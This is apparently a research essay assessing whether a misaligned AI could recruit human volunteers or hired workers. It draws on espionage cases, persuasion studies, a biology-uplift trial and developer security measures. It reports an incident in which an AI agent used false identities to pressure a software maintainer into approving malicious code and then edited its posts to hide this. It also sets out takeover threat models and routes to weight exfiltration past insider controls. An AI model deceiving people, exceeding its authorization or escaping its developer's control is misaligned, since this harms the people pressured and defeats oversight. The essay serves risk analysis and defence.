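It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI systems. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software, but a person can use those channels too, and an AI operating a web browser would look like a person. In the May data, the site labelled the requester as an agent or bot in only 72 of 779 real tasks, under 20 different names. The labels are unreliable, since all 99 February listings from the software channels were labelled "human". Workers therefore had no dependable way to tell who was hiring them.

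The low use reflected a shortage of serious employers, so it does not show that a misaligned AI would struggle to find workers. The February listings had attracted 50,953 applications, about 170 for each filled place. The typical price was $25 per worker. An AI with money could also use ordinary freelance sites, where people have long bought dubious services. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abusive work, such as creating fake accounts, in about 30% of jobs on one large site.

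Checking the work may be harder than finding someone to do it. An employer who cannot visit has to rely on evidence the worker sends, and 37% of the tasks in May asked for photographs. The task also has to look harmless, or the worker may refuse or call the police. Mehta and Deshkumar found people using the marketplace for fraud, but only suggestive evidence that AI agents used it in ways their users had not approved.

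### Accepting volunteers

Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose jokes inspired a cryptocurrency, shows how little effort this route can take. According to Stein's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the coin made the chatbot a millionaire. Nobody had to persuade the traders one by one.

An AI that wanted volunteers for something illegal would have a harder time getting them. It would have to let sympathizers know what it wanted without alerting its developer, and the people who have campaigned for AI systems so far have mostly done so openly and lawfully.

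### Cultivating people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence on whether AI can persuade people better than a human can. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the statement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

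| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their own past conversations. This coaching reduced the AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the improvement in the debaters' own results was small enough to be due to chance.

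The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it answered in under a second with almost 300 words, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the restriction. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore attribute most of its advantage to the amount of information it supplied. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who were given more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

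The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

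Giving away 21 pence is also very different from betraying an employer, for which a person could lose his job or his freedom. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and had no reason to report the conversation to anyone. A case officer usually works on a source for months, and a long list of facts may do little to persuade someone whose real trouble is debt or resentment. But a chatbot can talk to the same person every day, so fading might matter less than it did after one conversation, though the experiments did not test this.

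### A maintainer who refused

An AI agent has already tried to pressure a particular person into helping it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven AI models to test whether they could solve it. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

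In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It could write the code itself, but a human maintainer had to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

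AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm, but AISI says that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies unauthorized behaviour in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

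The conditions also made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access, had switched off filters against misuse and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not know how far the agent thought the people were part of a fictional test. If it did, the case is weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive real people, but the maintainer would have faced the same pressure either way.

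### The arguments about human help

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes in his Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* how human allies could help AIs avoid being shut down. He imagines hundreds of millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a person, working together to overthrow humanity. People could switch off the servers they run on, so the AIs would need property where they were safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent it in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice. The AIs could recruit these allies by deceiving them, threatening them or sincerely promising to treat them better once AI was in charge.

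Karnofsky also describes routes other than gaining allies. The AIs might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to work for it, or gain control of military equipment. On his account, recruiting people would help but might not be necessary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put even less weight on any single route. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of Sable, an AI that destroys humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page that accompanies the book, they explain that Sable has many options and that the story arbitrarily follows one of them. Showing that one step, such as finding human helpers, is implausible therefore doesn't refute their argument, because they expect a sufficiently capable AI to find another way.

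Having many options helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI has five possible routes, each with a 20% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 67%. If they all depend on the developer not noticing, that chance could be as low as 20%. A review in Lawfare accordingly treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed as a question Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled.

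Karnofsky's argument depends on cooperation between AIs. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he assumes they will cooperate from the start, including when he discusses bribing or fooling people. The Hugging Face attack makes the assumption more plausible, since hundreds of agents cooperated without permission. But they shared a narrow goal for a few days, which is much easier than keeping a vast conspiracy together.

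The best reason to think an AI would need people is that someone has to repair data centres and restart systems after failures. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they depended on us, and Lo and Zhao turn this idea into a mathematical model. In their model, helping people uses some of an AI system's resources, but people may restore it after a breakdown. If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, helpful systems are more likely to recover and can become more common over time.

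Even in the model, this protection disappears if people are not good enough at telling helpful systems from selfish ones, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. If AI cannot restore itself at all, it cannot drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers fall as the number of people falls. The model follows populations of AI systems over time, so it does not describe a single system with a plan.

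A misaligned AI could also depend on people without needing to recruit them. Technicians and power-station workers already keep AI systems running as part of their jobs. They would unknowingly help a misaligned AI until somebody discovered the problem and told them to stop.

### Where the comparison with espionage breaks down

Intelligence services value volunteers partly because it is hard to meet people with access to secrets. A chatbot does not have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and many of them describe their work, debts and quarrels without being asked. A user who starts a conversation has not volunteered to help a misaligned AI, but he has already made the first contact, which is the most awkward part of recruiting someone.

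Asking people for help would still be risky for the AI. If one request in 100 leads to a report, an AI that makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of being reported at least once. A foreign service that loses a case officer this way can carry on with its other officers, but copies of an AI share the same model. A developer who learns of one attempt can therefore search for others, retrain the model or withdraw it everywhere. This makes holding a huge number of conversations at once less of an advantage than it appears.

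However, developers have to look. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorized message boards from May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, according to Redwood Research's (2026) shorter account of the joint investigation. Developers also cannot read or correct a copy of an AI running on somebody else's computers.

The AI would have trouble trusting its volunteers. The KGB had to find and prepare a suitable officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, before it could plant him on the CIA, but a developer can invent thousands of sympathetic users in an afternoon to see how a model responds. An AI that knew this might refuse every offer, as Soviet military intelligence once did, and lose the sincere ones.

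Volunteers would have just as much trouble trusting the AI. A message supposedly from an escaped AI could come from a swindler, a foreign service or an undercover police officer. Even if the message were genuine, the AI might not be able to keep its promises, because its developer might retrain or delete it before the helper received anything. A case officer who offers a pension, by contrast, has a government behind him.

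### Reaching a particular person

Recruitment would be most useful when only a few people could provide what the AI needed. Suppose one user in 100,000 would volunteer to help a misaligned AI. Among 100 million users, there would be 1,000 volunteers. But if only 20 people could approve a certain change to a computer system, the chance that at least one of them would volunteer would be about 0.02%. Even if those 20 were a hundred times as likely to volunteer as other users, the chance would be only about 2%.

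Hiring does not solve this problem either, because a stranger paid $25 has no authority to give the approval. The AI would have to reach one of the 20 people and change their mind, and that person might not use that chatbot or answer messages from strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it is supposed to persuade.

A misaligned AI might bypass a person by manipulating the software he relies on. In AISI's test, the agent also sent messages and files intended to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. An official who lets an AI assistant act for him unchecked could give a misaligned AI what it needs without being recruited.

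## What access and competence volunteers would bring

A volunteer's usefulness to a misaligned AI would depend on what he can access and what he knows how to do. Almost any volunteer could post its messages or rent it a server, but even a million volunteers without access could not copy a file that only a few engineers can open.

### Who holds what an AI might want

The last column of this table gives rough judgements, not counts.

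| What the AI might want | Who holds it | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Employees who can reach the systems that store or run them | A minority of a developer's staff |
| Training methods and systems | Researchers, engineers and some executives | Much of a developer's technical staff |
| Computing power | For a small server, anyone who can pay; for a large cluster, a few companies | Millions for the first, very few for the second |
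| Money and legal identity | Anyone who can open an account or sign a contract | Most adults |
| Physical work | For simple tasks, anyone nearby; for data centres, the technicians | Most adults for the first, a small staff at each site for the second |
| Official decisions | The officials with authority, and their advisers | Often fewer than a few dozen for each decision |

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organization, warned that anyone who stole a model's weights could misuse the model almost without restraint. A misaligned AI might want a copy of its own weights on computers its developer does not control, because the developer could not retrain or shut down that copy. Outsiders can only guess how many employees could make such a copy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, left some details of how it controls access to weights out of its *Risk Report*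 (2026), citing public safety.

More people know how a developer trains its models than have access to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It is therefore harder to protect than the weights, and a volunteer could pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation.

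A misaligned AI might not need a volunteer's information, though. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was using its model Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. It also listed ways such a model could do serious damage by itself, such as tampering with the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company. An AI in that position already has much of an insider's access, so it would mainly need a person for things it is not allowed to do alone.

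Computing power, money and simple physical work are easier to find. The IT Army of Ukraine and Russian intelligence both got such help from strangers online. A misaligned AI with money could hire people for most of this, so volunteers would mostly save it money. But running a large model takes far more computing power than an ordinary cloud account provides, and few people could supply that much without someone noticing the bill.

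An AI that wants a particular official permit or order needs one of the few people who can issue it. It may already be talking with some of them. Anthropic offers a version of Claude for national security work. All its users hold at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that it did not monitor how they used it.

### An illustrative estimate

All the inputs in this estimate are invented. Suppose that 10,000 people at AI developers have access that a misaligned AI could use. Of these, 5% sympathize with AI systems strongly enough to consider helping one, 1% of the sympathizers would act, and half of those could deliver what the AI needed. The expected number of useful volunteers is

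10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Suppose 100 million members of the public use the AI, 1% of them sympathize, and 0.1% of the sympathizers would act. That gives 1,000 volunteers. But if only one person in 10,000 has useful access, the expected number of volunteers who have it is 0.1.

If people decide independently whether to volunteer, the chance of at least one useful volunteer among the insiders is 92%, and the chance of at least one volunteer with access among the public is about 10%.

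The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Result if ten times lower | Result if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Insiders (starting result 2.5)* | | | |
| Number of people | 10,000 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Share who sympathize | 5% | 0.25 | 25 |
| Share of those who would act | 1% | 0.25 | 25 |
| Share of those able to deliver | 50% | 0.25 | 5, because the share cannot exceed 100% |
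| *Public with access (starting result 0.1)* | | | |
| Number of users | 100 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share who sympathize | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of those who would act | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share with access | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

The estimate is a product of its inputs, so a tenfold change in almost any of them changes the result tenfold. The most uncertain inputs therefore matter most. A developer can count its staff, and surveys give some idea of how many people sympathize with AI, but the figure for the share who would act could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

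Data on American spies provide a rough check on the estimate's assumption that one insider in 2,000 would act. In the 1990s, there was fewer than one known volunteer every two years per million security clearances. At that rate, 10,000 insiders would produce a volunteer less than once in 200 years. The comparison is imperfect because some spies never became known, and because helping an AI might not feel like treason or carry the same penalty. But it suggests that 2.5 could be far too high.

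The estimate also implicitly assumes that insiders are more willing to help than the public. One in 10,000 of 100 million people is 10,000, so both halves of the estimate involve the same number of people with access. The insiders produce 25 times as many useful volunteers only because the estimate assumes they are five times as likely to sympathize and ten times as likely to act, then halves the total for those who can't deliver. At the public's rates, the 10,000 insiders would produce an average of only 0.05 useful volunteers, which means about a 5% chance of at least one.

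Kulveit's untested explanation of successionism suggests that insiders might be more willing than the public to volunteer. But insiders also see more of how models fail and know more about the danger of losing control of one, which could make them less willing.

The conclusion is firmer for tasks that require no special access. A tenfold error in any one input would still leave 100 public volunteers, enough for renting servers or delivering parcels. The AI would still have to find these volunteers or be found by them.

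### Whether AI advice can supply missing skill

Most of the 1,000 public volunteers would have no relevant training. In the IT Army, a small skilled team carried out the difficult intrusions while the crowd mostly supplied traffic. A capable AI could do skilled computer work itself, so a volunteer's lack of skill would matter mainly for physical work.

One randomized trial tested whether AI could teach novices difficult laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks (growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus) together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with the models' safety filters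 switched off, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Because the tasks were so hard, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

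The partial results were better for AI. People with access to AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that combined the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, though the trial does not establish one.

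The models helped least when a novice could not tell good advice from bad. For the DNA task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and the groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

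Volunteers working for a misaligned AI would in some ways be in a worse position than the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A volunteer would have to find these without attracting attention, and would also have to join the separate steps into a complete project.

In other ways the trial may understate what AI could do. The participants were in charge and had to work out what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. An AI directing the work could demand a photograph after each step and correct mistakes early. The models have also improved. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do.

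Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry but could not help novices enough for them to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and developing a new weapon is much harder than the tasks in the trial. For simpler jobs, such as replacing a part in a computer, written instructions and photographs might be enough.

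### How people without access get it

Advice cannot give a volunteer access to a locked room or the authority to approve a request, but people without authorized access can sometimes get secrets in other ways. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's data who began spying in 1990 or later, 29 (43%) held no security clearance when they started.

| What they relied on | People |
|---|---|
| Unclassified information | 11 |
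| Restricted but unclassified information | 5 |
| Classified information they remembered or had kept after losing access | 6 |
| An accomplice who had access or remembered classified information | 5 |
| Theft of classified information | 1 |
| A claim to have access | 1 |

Secrets were harder to reach than the 43% figure makes them appear. More than half of the 29 people in that group passed nothing classified, and another six had previously had access. Only six of the 67 obtained classified information through an accomplice or by theft.

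Accomplices were more important in earlier decades. Across all periods, Herbig counts 62 offenders without a clearance, 21 of whom worked with someone who had current access to classified information. An AI's sympathizer might likewise have no access but be the spouse or flatmate of someone who does. More people could therefore obtain a secret than hold it, although the person with access would still have to agree or be careless.

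Someone without access can also try to get a job that provides it. A Cuban intelligence official recruited Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers and told Kendall to look for work around Washington that would give him access to classified information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list placing job candidates among the threats to AI developers. Cuba could wait years for a recruit to gain access, but a misaligned AI might not be able to, because its developer could retrain or replace it within months.

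Some former officials passed on secrets from memory. A former researcher at an AI developer could describe a training technique that way, but nobody can memorize the weights of a large model.

### Insiders at AI developers

Some people with access to a developer's models are not its employees. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few of Anthropic's contractors from data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then used models unrelated to their assigned work.

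One of the models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. The flaw gave access to it for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any weights or reach customer data.

Nothing in this account suggests that they wanted to help an AI. But the route stayed open for several weeks before somebody outside the company reported it. If contractors count as insiders, the estimate's figure of 10,000 people may be too low, while its assumption that half of them could deliver something useful is probably too high.

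Blake Lemoine's job was to test Google's LaMDA chatbot, so he did not have to exploit a flaw to reach it. Neither case involved a person who controlled weights or training, so both are weak evidence of what such a person could do.

Defence insiders have a much longer record. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of removing material from the US Defense Department without permission. Most often they carried it out in a bag, briefcase or other everyday object. Brian Regan removed more than 20,000 pages in his gym bag. A commission set up after the Walker case had recommended making all bags subject to search, but the department did not adopt the idea, presumably because so many people pass through its buildings. More than 25,000 enter and leave the Pentagon every day.

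Jaros and colleagues concluded that the department watched electronic copying reasonably well but had done too little to stop people from physically carrying material out. An AI developer with good network monitoring could have the same weakness if someone can walk out with a storage drive.

They also found that other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in 32 of the 83 cases (39%). Nearly a quarter of the offenders had told someone other than an accomplice or handler about what they were doing. These findings are a good reason to make it easy for colleagues to report concerns, but they don't show how many offenders a report would have stopped. Hindsight may also make the warning signs look clearer than they were.

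### What developers do about insiders

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for a developer's techniques. Measures meant to stop insiders start at the third level, though some at the second would already hinder them.

| Level | Some measures that affect insiders | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Share sensitive work only with teams that need it; protect whistleblowers; follow set procedures when people leave | Low |
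| 3 | Screen new employees; monitor for unusual behaviour; divide research into formal compartments; ban personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| 4 | Require two people for the most sensitive access; make staff report relationships; restrict foreign travel; review publications and social media use | Limits on private life as well as work |
| 5 | Require government-style clearances; ban remote work; keep each person to one top compartment; provide living quarters on site | Severe limits on both |

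Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights. It also allows only approved software on employees' devices and makes people with special privileges in its cloud systems log in again every hour. In 2025 Anthropic described limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which help because a large model's weights take up so much space that they would take a long time to copy out.

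Two-person approval should make a lone volunteer much less useful. In the estimate, five insiders were willing to act before the final halving. If each made one request and a randomly chosen insider had to approve it, the chance that any of the five would be assigned another willing insider is about 0.2%. The bigger danger is a loyal colleague who approves requests without much thought. If approvers let through one improper request in ten, the chance that at least one of the five would succeed is 41%. An AI that could write a convincing reason for a request might raise that figure. A volunteer could also recruit a friend, as John Walker did, and have that friend approve the request.

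*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, quotes a policy that committed Anthropic to protecting weights against "basic" insiders but left "sophisticated" ones out of scope for ASL-3, its standard of protection for more capable models. The policy defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had access to systems that process weights or could request it for a limited time. Anthropic therefore made no commitment in the policy to protect weights against the employees who would be most useful to a misaligned AI. It used the same definition in February 2026, although its two-person rule applies to these employees too.

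Other developers may not be further ahead. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were only just finishing level 2 of RAND's similar scale for protecting weights and moving into level 3. This was a personal guess, because the laboratories do not publish such information.

The evidence that these measures work is also thin. RAND's levels for protecting techniques rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts at a May 2025 workshop and a review of published work and past cases. The experts agreed that people were among the greatest risks and that dividing up information was essential. Their guidance is useful, but nobody has measured how many insider acts the levels would prevent. In the contractor case, a tip revealed the problem, which suggests that reporting channels help, but this is only one case.

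Dividing information into compartments also has a particular weakness at AI developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access could show an employee material from a compartment he is not allowed to enter. If that assistant is the misaligned AI, it can already see across the compartments and does not need a volunteer to carry information between them.

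Screening for sympathizers would not stop loyal employees from helping a misaligned AI by mistake, for example by accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described new controls to prevent such accidents.

The burden on staff grows quickly at the higher security levels. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, which is difficult if nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Some of RAND's experts with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that the most elaborate physical measures were necessary or worth the money. Rules about travel, relationships and social media could also cause resentment, which is part of how an insider becomes hostile in the critical-path model.

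Reporting channels and whistleblower protections cost much less, and they could also help with sympathizers in a way that surveillance cannot. An employee who believes his company is mistreating an AI, or using it dangerously, has less reason to act in secret if he can complain openly and keep his job.
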